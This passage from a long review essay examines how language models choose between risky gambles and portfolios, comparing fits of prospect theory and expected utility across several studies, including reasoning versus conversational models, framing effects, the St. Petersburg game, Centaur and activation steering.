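The gap in conversational models probably arises because averaging a list of payoffs is hard to do without intermediate steps. A reasoning model can count the payoffs and write out the sum, while a model that answers immediately has to estimate the average without writing out the calculation. A history also contains less information than the odds. In 20 draws, an outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear about 12% of the time, and a chooser who sees no $7 payoffs has good reason to avoid that option. But this can't be the main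 reason for the gap, because the frontier reasoning models faced the same task and changed much less. The length of the list doesn't explain the gap either, since even 100 payoffs take up only a small part of the text that these models can handle at once, and frontier conversational models came closer to the maximiser with 100 payoffs than with 20.

When given histories of outcomes instead of the odds, nearly all the open models, including those that reason, moved far from maximising expected payoff. The shift was bigger in models with about 30 billion parameters than in those with about 7 billion, although the larger models still came closer to maximising. A model that chooses by expected payoff when the prompt states the odds may therefore not do so when it has to estimate them, as it usually would in practice.

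### What training in mathematics changes

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in both versions, such as the conversational Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which has extra training in mathematics. When the odds were stated, the mathematical version chose almost exactly as the maximiser would, while the conversational version was much less reliable and chose between losses nearly at random. The researchers found a similar contrast in the Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B families and conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is probably the main difference.

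Researchers can test the Olmo models after each stage of post-training. The contrast was already present after the first stage, in which developers train a model on example responses. Later stages, including reinforcement learning, had no systematic effect on choices with stated odds. This is a reason to doubt that rewards for correct answers created these models' preference for expected payoff, although the example responses may have come from models trained with such rewards.

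According to Ge and colleagues, Olmo's developers built the conversational version from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, so the conversational version had already been trained on the reasoning examples. Further training on conversational examples must then have weakened its tendency to choose by expected payoff. Training in mathematics may be necessary for that tendency, but it is not enough if later training teaches the model to answer without working through the problem.

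The comparison also doesn't show whether mathematical training changes what a model wants or only what it can calculate. A conversational model may be trying to pick the higher expected payoff and getting the arithmetic wrong. Researchers could test this by putting the expected payoffs in the prompt. If the conversational model then chose like the maximiser, its earlier choices were mistakes. If it still took the sure $3,500, it was probably averse to risk.

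### How prospect theory can fit best without loss aversion

Marks and Vollberg seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They offered nine post-trained models 50:50 gambles with stakes of up to £12. In some, a model could win or lose money or refuse the bet. In others, it chose between a gamble and a sure gain or a sure loss. They ran each model as 30 simulated participants, making 90 choices each, and compared how well several formulas fitted those choices. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine models.

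Yet the models showed little loss aversion, which is one of the main ideas in prospect theory. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with human averages of around 2. Even that range overstates the loss aversion of most models, because the 1.59 came from Llama 4 Maverick, the only model for which prospect theory was not the best fit, and no formula fitted its choices well. Among the other eight models, the highest λ was 1.19.

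Both results can be true because prospect theory includes expected value as a special case, in which the value function is straight, λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities. Prospect theory can therefore fit a model's choices best even if its predictions differ only slightly from those of expected value, provided that the differences match the choices.

Five of the models (Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano) accepted at least 94% of gambles that had a higher expected value than the alternative and at most 10% of those that had a lower one. When the expected values were equal, these models gambled only 14% to 38% of the time. Expected value can't explain this, since it predicts an even split.

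A small amount of loss aversion can. Suppose a chooser has a straight value function, a λ of 1.05 and a β of 10 in the rule for noise. An even chance of winning or losing £5 is worth

0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.05 × 5 = −0.125,

so the chooser accepts it 22% of the time. If the possible win rises to £6, the value becomes 0.375 and the chooser accepts 98% of the time. If the win falls to £4, the chooser almost never accepts. This chooser follows expected value nearly everywhere and is cautious when the options are tied. A person with a λ of 2.25 and the same straight value function would refuse to risk £5 until the possible win passed £11.25.

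In about a fifth of the choices, the gamble and the sure option had the same expected value, and these ties had a large influence on the comparison. The expected-value formula predicted 81.7% of GPT-5-nano's choices correctly, while the most flexible version of prospect theory predicted 95.1%. Almost all of the expected-value formula's errors were ties in which the model took the sure option. Marks and Vollberg count a prediction of exactly 50% as a prediction that the model will gamble, so the formula is marked wrong on these ties even though it favours neither option. Prospect theory still did better on their main measure, which uses the predicted probabilities and penalises extra parameters.

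The study's version of expected utility was also unusually weak. It assumes that a loss lowers utility by as much as an equal gain raises it, so it predicts an even split whenever a model could win or lose the same amount. In the classical theory, utility depends on total wealth, and a risk-averse person turns down every such bet. Such a formula might have explained the models' caution without any loss aversion. The two theories differ on sure losses. Classical risk aversion predicts accepting a loss of £5 over an even chance of losing £10, while prospect theory with a curved value function predicts taking the gamble. The published figures for ties combine gains, losses and mixed bets, so they can't be used to tell which theory is right.

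The experiment also could not test the idea that people give too much weight to small chances, because every gamble was 50:50 and the formulas left out probability weighting. The fourfold pattern, in which people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, therefore did not affect the result.

The two studies' results on this question agree more than their conclusions suggest. At least three of the five models that followed expected value most closely are reasoning models. The three that followed it least, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, are conversational. GPT-4o-mini gambled 54% of the time even when the gamble had the lower expected value. Ge and colleagues found roughly the same division between reasoning and conversational models, but they offered no choices between options with exactly equal expected value, so their study had fewer opportunities to detect the reasoning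 models' caution.

How the gambles were presented could change which theory fit best. When GPT-5-nano received all its gambles in a single list, it accepted 44% of ties instead of 14%, and expected value became the best-fitting formula. In a second task about buying shares, when the choices came one at a time, it accepted every bet with a higher expected value and refused all ties and all bets with a lower expected value. Any λ slightly above 1 would produce these choices, so Marks and Vollberg decline to interpret the estimate of 1.11 that their software returned.

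### Ratings of how outcomes would feel

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing each amount, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). In people, feelings are one possible source of loss aversion. The researchers take no position on whether models feel anything and treat the ratings only as reports.

When a model rated one outcome at a time, its ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then levelled off. In eight of the nine models, gains produced stronger ratings than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave gains of £6 to £12 the maximum rating of about 50 but rated losses of the same size at about −25. In the ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, gains produced stronger ratings only above about £2. People who did a similar task in an earlier study rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

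A base model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the same bias towards gains, so the bias is not just a result of training chatbots to sound cheerful. The researchers treat this evidence as preliminary because it came from an earlier experiment with slightly different prompts. They suggest that the bias may come from the training text, since people use positive words more often than negative ones.

Two models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the outcomes in a single list. Their ratings then became almost proportional to the money, so they rated £10 as feeling roughly ten times as good as £1. In the gambling task, the bias towards gains disappeared in GPT-5-nano and became a small bias towards losses in Kimi K2.5. When the models rated outcomes one at a time but could see their previous ratings, the results fell in between. A model therefore seems to work out each rating from whatever is available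 for comparison, rather than from a fixed value for each outcome.

Gemini 3 Flash took only 26% of the gambles that were tied with the sure option. If its isolated ratings had guided its choices, it should have gambled readily, because an even chance of winning or losing £10 would have an average rating of about 12, well above zero. Marks and Vollberg tested whether ratings predict choices by replacing money with each simulated participant's own ratings in a formula for choice. The ratings predicted choices worse than money did in most conditions. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings. Even then, prospect theory did better once the researchers fitted it separately to each simulated participant, so differences in how participants valued money could explain the result.

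Models may not have separate values for feelings and choices, because a choice always involves a comparison, and ratings of feelings also lose most of their bias in comparisons. Still, a researcher who wants to know which bets a model will accept should not rely on asking how it would feel about winning.

### Stories in which every option has the same expected value

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) wrote scenarios in which a model chose between a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same expected value. For instance, a coach could gain half a point for certain, take a 50% chance of one point or take a 25% chance of two points. Each scenario had one version about gaining something and another about avoiding a loss. He tested five models, including the reasoning model o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its reasoning turned on.

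Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking when the choice is about losses. Payne found this in some scenarios but not in others:

| Scenario | Chose the safe option, gain version | Chose the safe option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Sports championship | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Maritime crisis | 55% | 24% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

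The wording of the scenario therefore mattered as much as whether it concerned gains or losses. The career scenario reversed the usual effect in every model, and the merger and trade scenarios had little effect overall. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same decisions in purely mathematical form, the framing effect disappeared.

The championship result is the most dramatic, but it is weak evidence for prospect theory because the two versions describe different situations. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, so a sure half-point lead could win the title. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and keeping the deficit from growing by half a point will not save the game. A coach who cares only about winning should play safe in the first case and take risks in the second, without distorting values or probabilities. Such a coach could be maximising expected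 utility, with utility that depends on who wins rather than on the number of points.

That objection applies less obviously to the border dispute, where the shift was smaller but still large. However, the loss version of a political story can also suggest that the situation is more serious or that negotiation has already failed. Payne's results show that models respond to such cues, but not that they use a value function with a bend at zero. He argues that the models have learned from language which kinds of situation call for boldness.

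The results also help explain why reasoning does little to reduce the effect of wording in some tasks. In the study by Ge and colleagues, reasoning models hardly reacted to changes of presentation, because they could work out which option had the higher expected payoff. In Payne's championship scenario, o3's choices changed almost as much between versions as GPT-4o's did. The three options there have equal expected value, so a model that calculates it must still choose on some other basis. This fits Payne's finding that models which calculated expected values in their explanations were not noticeably less susceptible to framing.

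### When words replace numbers

People giving advice often say that something is "likely" or "doubtful" without stating a probability. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, examined whether a model's prospect-theory parameters stay stable when such words replace numerical probabilities. They began with numerical probabilities, using lotteries that economists had designed to measure people's attitudes to risk.

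The results were poor even with numbers. Two of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B, failed to meet modest standards for an acceptable fit. The other five had similar exponents, between 0.43 and 0.60, which suggests risk aversion, but their estimated λ ranged from 0.01, or almost no concern about losses, to 4.00.

The fits for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are hard to interpret because the researchers told both models to reason but forbade them to calculate expected values. In the other studies, reasoning models choose differently from people mainly because they make that calculation. The fits therefore describe how these two models choose when they aren't allowed to use their usual method.

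The other problem is that the formula fixes β at 1, which leaves no adjustable parameter for noise, so careless choices get counted as preferences. Suppose a model offered a sure $50 or a 50% chance of $120 aims for the higher expected value, but makes enough mistakes that it gambles only 70% of the time. With an exponent of 1, the formula predicts that it will gamble more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering the exponent to about 0.83 gives the correct 70%, but a reader would then conclude that the model is risk averse when it is only unreliable. Some of the apparent risk aversion in the study may come from such mistakes.

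Wang, Lin and colleagues then estimated the probability each model assigned to 14 phrases, such as "likely". The model chose between a stated chance of a prize and a "likely" chance of the same prize. If it picked each equally often when the stated chance was 70%, they inferred that it treated "likely" as 70%. Finally, they replaced numbers in the original lotteries with the closest phrases and estimated the parameters again.

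Replacing the numerical probabilities with phrases meant to be equivalent disrupted the models' choices and changed their parameters. The researchers conclude that models' attitudes to risk are probably not robust when odds are expressed in words. A measure of a model's caution based on exact odds may therefore not predict how it will respond to a question about a "possible" recession.

It is less clear that the attitudes themselves changed. A model that dislikes vague odds, as people do with Ellsberg's urn, would avoid the "likely" option in the matching task, and the researchers would infer too low a probability for the phrase. Rescaling could also mislead. The probabilities of a lottery's two outcomes must add up to 100%, but a model's readings of two separate phrases usually won't, so the researchers rescaled them, turning readings of 40% and 80% into 33% and 67%. A model that did not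 make the same adjustment would seem to have new preferences when it was only using different odds from the researchers'.

### Caution about portfolios

In the lotteries, a conversational model might depart from expected value because it can't calculate it. Buchanan and Foster removed that difficulty by stating each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation in the prompt, so a model choosing by expected return alone could pick the larger number. None of the twelve models did this consistently, and all of them traded some expected return for lower risk, even though they had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first.

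Buchanan and Foster measured this caution with a quadratic utility function. If m is the expected return and s the standard deviation, both in percentage points, the value of a portfolio is

V = m − b(m² + s²),

where b measures risk aversion and a value of 0 means that only the expected return matters. The estimates of b ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

The difference is large enough to change decisions. One portfolio might return 8% on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. By the formula, the second portfolio is better if b is below about 0.0069. Qwen 3 should therefore choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 the safer one, while GPT-4o, with an estimate of 0.007, should be almost indifferent.

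Buchanan and Foster assumed expected utility theory and did not test it against a rival, so their results don't show that it fits better than prospect theory. Applying prospect theory requires knowing which returns count as losses and how likely each one is, and an average and a standard deviation don't specify that. The formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open models' scores for the two options. This good fit shows that the models trade off return against risk smoothly, but many other formulas that reward high returns and penalise variation might have done nearly as well.

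Taken literally, the quadratic formula also implies that utility peaks at a return of 1/(2b) and falls after that. For Ministral 3, the peak is at about 44%, so it would prefer a gain of 44% to a gain of 60%. The study included portfolios with standard deviations of up to 55%, so returns that high would not be rare. The estimates are therefore best read as summaries of how cautious the models were in this task.

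The models' caution may also be specific to investing. Financial writing usually treats a high standard deviation as a drawback, and advisers recommend accepting a lower return if it is steadier. A model that learned this convention would look risk averse when choosing between portfolios but might still choose by expected payoff when the same amounts appeared as lottery prizes.

### Fitting past choices and predicting new ones

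Most of these results show how well a formula fits the choices used to set its parameters. A flexible formula can fit those choices well even if it is wrong about how the model chooses. A good theory of a model's choices also has to predict choices that were not used in the fitting, preferably between gambles of a different kind.

The prospect-theory fits by Ge and colleagues show that we may learn little from a good fit. GPT-5.1's fitted exponent was 0.87, which describes someone who dislikes risk, and its probability-weighting parameter was 0.81. For Olmo-3-32B-Think, the values were 1.33, which describes someone who likes risk, and 1.16. Both fits were nearly perfect for gambles with stated odds, because both sets of parameters predict choosing the gamble with the higher expected payoff in all three pairs. Choices between these pairs therefore can't show whether a model dislikes risk,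 likes it, or simply maximises expected payoff.

The human estimates were even less stable. With one version of the formula, people's exponent was 0.87, close to that of most models. With another version that fitted about as well, it was 0.04, which implies an extreme aversion to risk. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the parameters as precise, and rely mainly on the contrast between reasoning and conversational models, which also appears in the raw choices.

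However, they tested their formulas on data held back from the fitting. For the frontier reasoning models, the predictions correlated with actual choices at 0.94 or higher, with both stated odds and histories. For the conversational models, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.87 with stated odds and 0.45 to 0.58 with histories. The reasoning models were therefore easier to predict, at least in this experiment. But every choice came from the same three pairs of gambles, so success on the held-back data is little evidence that the formulas would predict choices between different kinds of gambles.

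Buchanan and Foster used new portfolios to check the two models whose risk aversion they had set by training, but not the twelve original models. Marks and Vollberg judged their formulas on the same choices they had fitted, as did Wang, Lin and colleagues. Marks and Vollberg penalize extra parameters, which makes a complicated formula less likely to score best by matching noise, but doesn't test whether the formula would work for gambles that are not 50:50. Payne compared how often models picked each option and fitted no formula.

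A more demanding test would fit expected utility theory and prospect theory to a model's choices about 50:50 gambles, then use them to predict its choices at other odds. The two theories can assign the same value to a 50% chance of $100 but differ on whether a 5% chance of $100 is worth more than $5. If researchers offered the model either that 5% chance or a sure $5, its choice would count against one of the theories, and they could not adjust either theory's parameters afterwards to fit the result.

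The table sets out what each study supports and its most important weakness:

| Study | Models | Task | Best-fitting theory | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 20, both reasoning and conversational | Three pairs of gambles, with stated odds or histories | Expected payoff for frontier reasoning models; no close match for conversational ones | Only three pairs, picked to show how people depart from expected payoff |
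| Marks and Vollberg | Nine post-trained models | 50:50 gambles for up to £12 | Prospect theory for eight, with little loss aversion | No test of probability weighting or of new choices |
| Payne | Five, two of them with reasoning | Stories with three options of equal expected value | No formula fitted; the framing effect matched prospect theory in some stories only | Gain and loss versions can describe different situations |
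| Wang, Lin and colleagues | Seven, mostly small | Lotteries with odds in numbers, then in words | Prospect theory, with an acceptable fit for five | No parameter for noise, and a ban on calculating expected value |
| Buchanan and Foster | Twelve, answering without reasoning | Pairs of portfolios | Expected utility with a quadratic function, which the study assumed | No comparison with prospect theory |

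## Whether changing the chooser or the gamble changes the choice as it would in people

A formula that fits a model's choices describes one chooser facing one kind of offer. Andreas's argument that a language model is a model of agents also predicts how those choices should change. If the model infers who is choosing and bases its answer on that (claims C1 and C2), its answer should change when the prompt describes a richer or bolder chooser, and it should respond to a change in the gamble roughly as that chooser would.

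### Cutting short a game with infinite expected value

The St. Petersburg game pays $2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on the nth toss. Each possible toss adds (1/2ⁿ) × $2ⁿ = $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Yet people offer only small sums to play.

In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay. Most gave modest answers too. At a temperature of 0, where a model's answers vary least, 25 models made finite bids, with a median of $20. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 did, with a median of $10.

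The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses. A player who gets 20 tails in a row wins $2²⁰, or $1,048,576, so the expected value is

20 × $1 + (1/2²⁰) × $2²⁰ = $21.

The final dollar comes from the prize for 20 tails. Without that prize, the game would be worth $20.

In this version, Huang and colleagues classified 25 of the 28 models as "computationally rational" at the lower temperature and 26 at the higher one. Most of these models bid exactly $21, although the label also covers infinite or impossible bids.

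Bidding $10 for the endless game and $21 for the short one makes no sense for anyone who prefers more money to less. If heads comes up within 20 tosses, the two games pay the same. If it doesn't, the short game pays $1,048,576 and the endless one pays at least twice that. The endless game is therefore never worse, whatever the player's attitude to risk. Doubting that anyone could pay the largest prizes doesn't justify bidding more for the short game either, because at worst the two games are then equally good. The published figures imply that at least 11 models bid more for the short game at the higher temperature.

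These models probably did not apply the same attitude to risk in both games. The short game has a definite expected value, which a model can calculate and give as its bid. The endless game has no finite expected value, so the bid must come from somewhere else. It may come from published discussions of this paradox or from the prompt, in which the models were asked for "a specific number in dollars (e.g., 10, 20, 100, etc.)". The two median bids match the first two of those examples.

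The low bids don't seem to come from overlooking the infinite expected value. When Huang and colleagues had the models calculate it before bidding, 23 of the 28 still made finite bids, with medians of $10 and $20. The researchers excluded several models that got the calculation wrong, including Llama 3 70B, so the sample favours models that are good at it.

### Repeated play, wealth and occupation

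Huang and colleagues also varied the number of plays and the player's circumstances. They labelled each model's pattern of bids "human-like", "computationally rational" or, if it fitted neither description, "conditionally rational":

| Change | Human-like pattern | Computationally rational pattern | Models with the computationally rational pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 tosses | A lower bid than for the endless game | $21 | 25 or 26 of 28 |
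| 100 plays, with $10,000 to spend | More than for one play, but under $100 per play | $100 per play | 13 or 15 |
| Savings of $100 or $10,000 | A limited rise with wealth | All the savings | 13 |
| A low-, middle- or high-income job | A higher bid at each step | An infinite or similarly extreme bid | None |

Paying $100 for each of 100 plays would use up the $10,000. The player would lose money more than 97% of the time, because breaking even almost always requires a prize of at least $8,192. Someone who cares only about expected value should still pay it, but should also pay any price for the original game. Only two or three models made infinite bids on the original game, so most of those that staked everything on repeated play had been cautious in the original.

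The label for wealth is reasonable, because under logarithmic utility, which Bernoulli proposed for this game, someone with $100 should pay up to about $8 and someone with $10,000 up to about $14. Only 5 of the 28 models raised their bids with wealth in this limited way. Another 10 responded weakly or not at all, and the remaining 13 mostly bid everything they had.

The label for the 20-toss game is less fair. A chooser with square-root utility who starts with nothing values the endless game at $5.83 and the short one at $5.82. Both bids round to $6, so Huang and colleagues would not count this chooser as human-like, even though it shows the caution that the paradox made famous. They also cite research suggesting that people bid close to the game's median payoff, which is the same in both versions, so someone who bid that way would also fail the test.

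The test of occupation has a similar problem. The prompts described an agricultural sorter, a nurse and a computer systems manager, whose average pay in Washington ranges from about $37,000 to $235,000. If each had savings equal to a year's pay, logarithmic utility would give bids of about $16, $18 and $19. A model that rounded these to the nearest $5 would fail because it would give the nurse and the manager the same bid. At each step, 22 to 24 models failed to raise their bids, but many people might fail as well. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask people the same questions.

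These doubts affect how many models count as human-like, but the jump to $21 remains a problem because neither expected utility theory nor any sensible account of a cautious person can explain it.

Huang and colleagues also added the words "Imagine you are a human" to the question. Of the 112 patterns across the four changes, the number classified as human-like rose from 13 to 27 at the lower temperature, but 65% of the patterns neither improved nor worsened. This is weak evidence against Andreas, because people wrote nearly all the training text, so the cue adds little information about who is answering. A description of someone's savings should be much more informative, and most models handled that badly.

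### Predicting what other people will choose

A model that gives odd answers when choosing for itself might still accurately predict how people choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking five models from 2024 to predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of human choices between gambles. At least 15 people had answered each problem.

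When GPT-4o worked through each problem first, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, but only 0.61 with people's actual choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. The models did not do well without reasoning either. GPT-4-Turbo's predictions then looked like a mixture of two methods, one of which weighted every outcome equally, regardless of its probability.

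The form of the question could explain part of this result, but it is not the main explanation. If 60% of people choose gamble A, the best guess about any one of them is A, so a predictor that knew only this percentage would answer A for every person and make people look unanimous. However, when Liu, Geng and colleagues asked the models what proportion of people would choose each option, the predictions were only slightly less rational.

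GPT-4o's predictions changed with who was choosing. When asked about monkeys instead of people, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually done. This supports the idea that the description of an agent shapes the output. But GPT-4o predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did, so a model can take account of who is choosing and still predict the choice badly.

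Models did far better in a second task, where they were shown which set of objects someone had picked and had to infer what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences from the same choices. When people interpret someone's behaviour, they tend to assume that the person chooses rationally, and the models' inferences fit the same assumption.

The two results fit together if models have learned how people explain one another. Text contains many remarks such as "she took the job because she wanted the money", which present a choice as a sensible way to get something. It contains far fewer records of people choosing between an 80% chance of $4 and a sure $3. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' point that training text mainly records what people say and does not directly record what they do.

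Newer models may differ. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a wide range of tasks designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more humanlike answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases. These were the models' own answers rather than predictions about people, and answers can be humanlike on average without varying correctly between different kinds of people.

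### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

If ordinary text contains too few human choices, researchers can add more. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 psychology experiments into a text dataset, Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on this dataset, training only a small set of added parameters, and named the result Centaur.

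Researchers tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of its training. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each experiment. (These are geometric averages, calculated from the published scores.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's behaviour in some experiments unlike those in its training, including one on logical reasoning.

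Centaur's advantage is less clear for gambles. In most tests, its input included everything the participant had done so far. When Binz and colleagues removed that history and had Centaur predict each choice from choices13k separately, it did no better than the specialised model for gambles. Both achieved about half of what the researchers estimated to be possible, given how variable people's choices are. Centaur's training data probably included other participants' answers to many of the same gambles, so this was not a hard test of generalisation.

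The history helps Centaur predict choices, as we would expect from Andreas's account. Someone who has taken five long shots in a row is more likely to take the next one, just as a forum user who mentions lottery tickets is more likely to be a gambler. But Centaur could also benefit from the history without representing the person, for example by learning that people often press the same key twice.

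Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, present evidence for this less flattering explanation. They tested Centaur on four tasks it was especially good at, none of which involved choosing between gambles with stated odds. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when Liu and Ding removed the instructions, and on two when they left only the record of which keys the participant had pressed. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, which they cite, reached a similar conclusion after removing crucial information from the instructions.

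Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted what the participants had done, which they count as a failure to understand the order. That seems too harsh, because the text still showed the participant pressing other keys, and a good predictor should have treated this as evidence that the participant was not following the order. Centaur's predictions were also significantly worse in all the altered versions than in the original, so it was using the instructions and descriptions as well as the patterns.

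Other critics, Science (2025) reported, object that Centaur behaves in ways no person could: it can recall far too many digits and produce superhuman reaction times. Such behavior limits its use as a simulated participant in new experiments but has little bearing on its accuracy in familiar ones.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises the dataset but disputes that Centaur contributes much to a theory of the mind. Binz and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not, then revised the rule until it was as accurate as Centaur. People can read and test the revised rule, although Centaur remains as hard to interpret as any other large model.

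### Describing a bold chooser or showing its choices

The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to ask. Wang and colleagues gave six small models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance, with prompts that were neutral, aggressive or cautious in tone. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks:

| Model | Cautious prompt | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt |
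|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 |

All the scores moved in the right direction, and the gap between the cautious and aggressive prompts was wider in the instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. This is consistent with Andreas's account, since post-training teaches a model to follow a description of its role. The questionnaire measures attitudes to financial risk, so these results don't show whether the aggressive prompt would also make a model's answers about dangerous sports less cautious.

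Examples worked much worse than descriptions. Wang and colleagues invented choosers with known utility functions and showed the models up to 40 of a chooser's decisions before asking for the next one. The models did no better with 40 examples than with none. Yet someone who knew the utility function could have predicted between 94% and nearly 100% of the choices, so the examples contained plenty of information.

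This counts against Andreas's account more directly than the St. Petersburg results do. A model that infers an agent from text should be able to infer a cautious agent from 40 cautious decisions. But the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and may have been unable to infer an attitude to risk from the numbers. Centaur is larger and was trained extensively on human choices, so its success with personal histories does not contradict this result.

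### Training a new attitude to risk

Training models on the same kind of choices worked, although giving them examples in the prompt had not. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which makes the target chooser's option more probable relative to the alternative. The six targets included choosers with different levels of risk aversion, a risk-seeking chooser and a prospect-theory chooser with a λ of 2.25. After training, the models matched between 85% and 98% of the target's choices between new pairs of lotteries. When there were four lotteries to choose from, they matched between 71% and 94% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing.

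The attitude to risk that the models learned from lotteries carried over only partly to other kinds of risk. Some of the trained models answered a questionnaire about financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks. The model with the most risk-seeking training was the most willing to take financial risks, and it rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other models did. But the models differed much less in their willingness to take risks outside finance.

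Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to make risky choices also described themselves as risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues' questionnaire results agree with this, since answering a questionnaire is a form of self-description. The persona selection model would explain both findings by treating the training as evidence about the Assistant's character. A strict version of that theory, though, predicts that the change would spread further beyond money than it did.

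Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, trained four small models to express a personality and then tested how this affected their choices about gambles. They used about 12,000 pairs of responses to train the models towards either "Thinking", which emphasises logic and consistency, or "Feeling", which emphasises empathy and personal values. These categories come from the Myers-Briggs personality test. The training barely changed scores on tests of general ability, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the differences in behaviour.

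In three of the four models, the Thinking version was more likely than the Feeling version to choose the gamble with the less variable payoff. In another task, a model chose between a machine with one known past payoff and a machine with three known past payoffs. The Thinking version took more risk in this task, choosing the less familiar machine more often than the Feeling version in all four models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the Thinking version chose it 84% of the time and the Feeling version 31%.

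The training changed choices in both tasks, but not along a single scale from cautious to bold. The tasks involve different kinds of uncertainty. The gambles have stated odds, while the machines' odds are unknown, so trying the less familiar machine can provide useful information when several choices remain. Liu, Wang and colleagues did not compare these patterns with the choices of people who score high on Thinking or Feeling, so their results cannot show whether the models changed as people would.

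They also gave trained models a prompt for the opposite personality. When prompted to prefer Thinking, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose the less familiar machine 66% of the time, compared with 79% for the untrained model with the same prompt, so some effect of the training remained. On gambles, the prompt outweighed the training. The untrained model chose the more variable option 55% of the time without a prompt, while the Feeling version chose it 70% of the time without the prompt and 24% with it.

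Across all their tasks, 74% of the effects of training kept their direction under an opposing prompt. This figure can overstate how well training holds up, because an effect counts as retained however much the prompt weakens it. Even so, one cannot rely on a bold instruction to cancel a cautious disposition, or on a cautious instruction to cancel a bold one.

### Changing the attitude through internal activity

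Researchers can also alter a model's choices without retraining it or changing the prompt. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths did this with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (2025). They first had the model choose between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. Gambles that the model tended to choose stayed in longer, so the researchers could infer its preferences from the record.

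The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity as it judged how appealing each gamble was, to find an activity pattern that tracked these preferences. Adding this pattern to the model's activity made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it made the model choose safe ones more often. They tested this on four gambles like those that reveal the fourfold pattern in people, including an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. An activity pattern based on the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety" had little effect, so the model's representation of risk seems to be separate from its willingness to take risks.

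Beyond gambling, the same method changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, and what it wrote about them. With the pattern added, the model called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense compared to some other types of theft".

This is wider than the spread that Wang and colleagues found after training, but the two results are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues picked the most effective layer separately for choices and for ratings, and the layers were far apart (39 and 8). They therefore did not show that the same change to the model alters both.

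The pattern may also represent something other than an attitude to risk. With prizes of $0, $50 and $100, even a cautious chooser will prefer a 90% chance of $100 to a 10% chance, so a pattern that tracks preferences may mostly track how good a gamble is. Adding the pattern could then make gambles, and perhaps other things, seem more attractive, which would also explain why theft sounded less serious. Comparing gambles with the same expected value but different amounts of risk would separate the two explanations. If the pattern still distinguished the gambles the model preferred, it would be much better evidence of an internal state that works like a taste for risk.

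## Which measurements predict what a model will do elsewhere

A chatbot that prefers a sure $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million might still encourage a user to leave a steady job and retrain. Real decisions rarely have stated odds or a single payoff. A test of a model's attitude to risk therefore helps users only if it predicts what the model will advise them to do or what it will do with their money.

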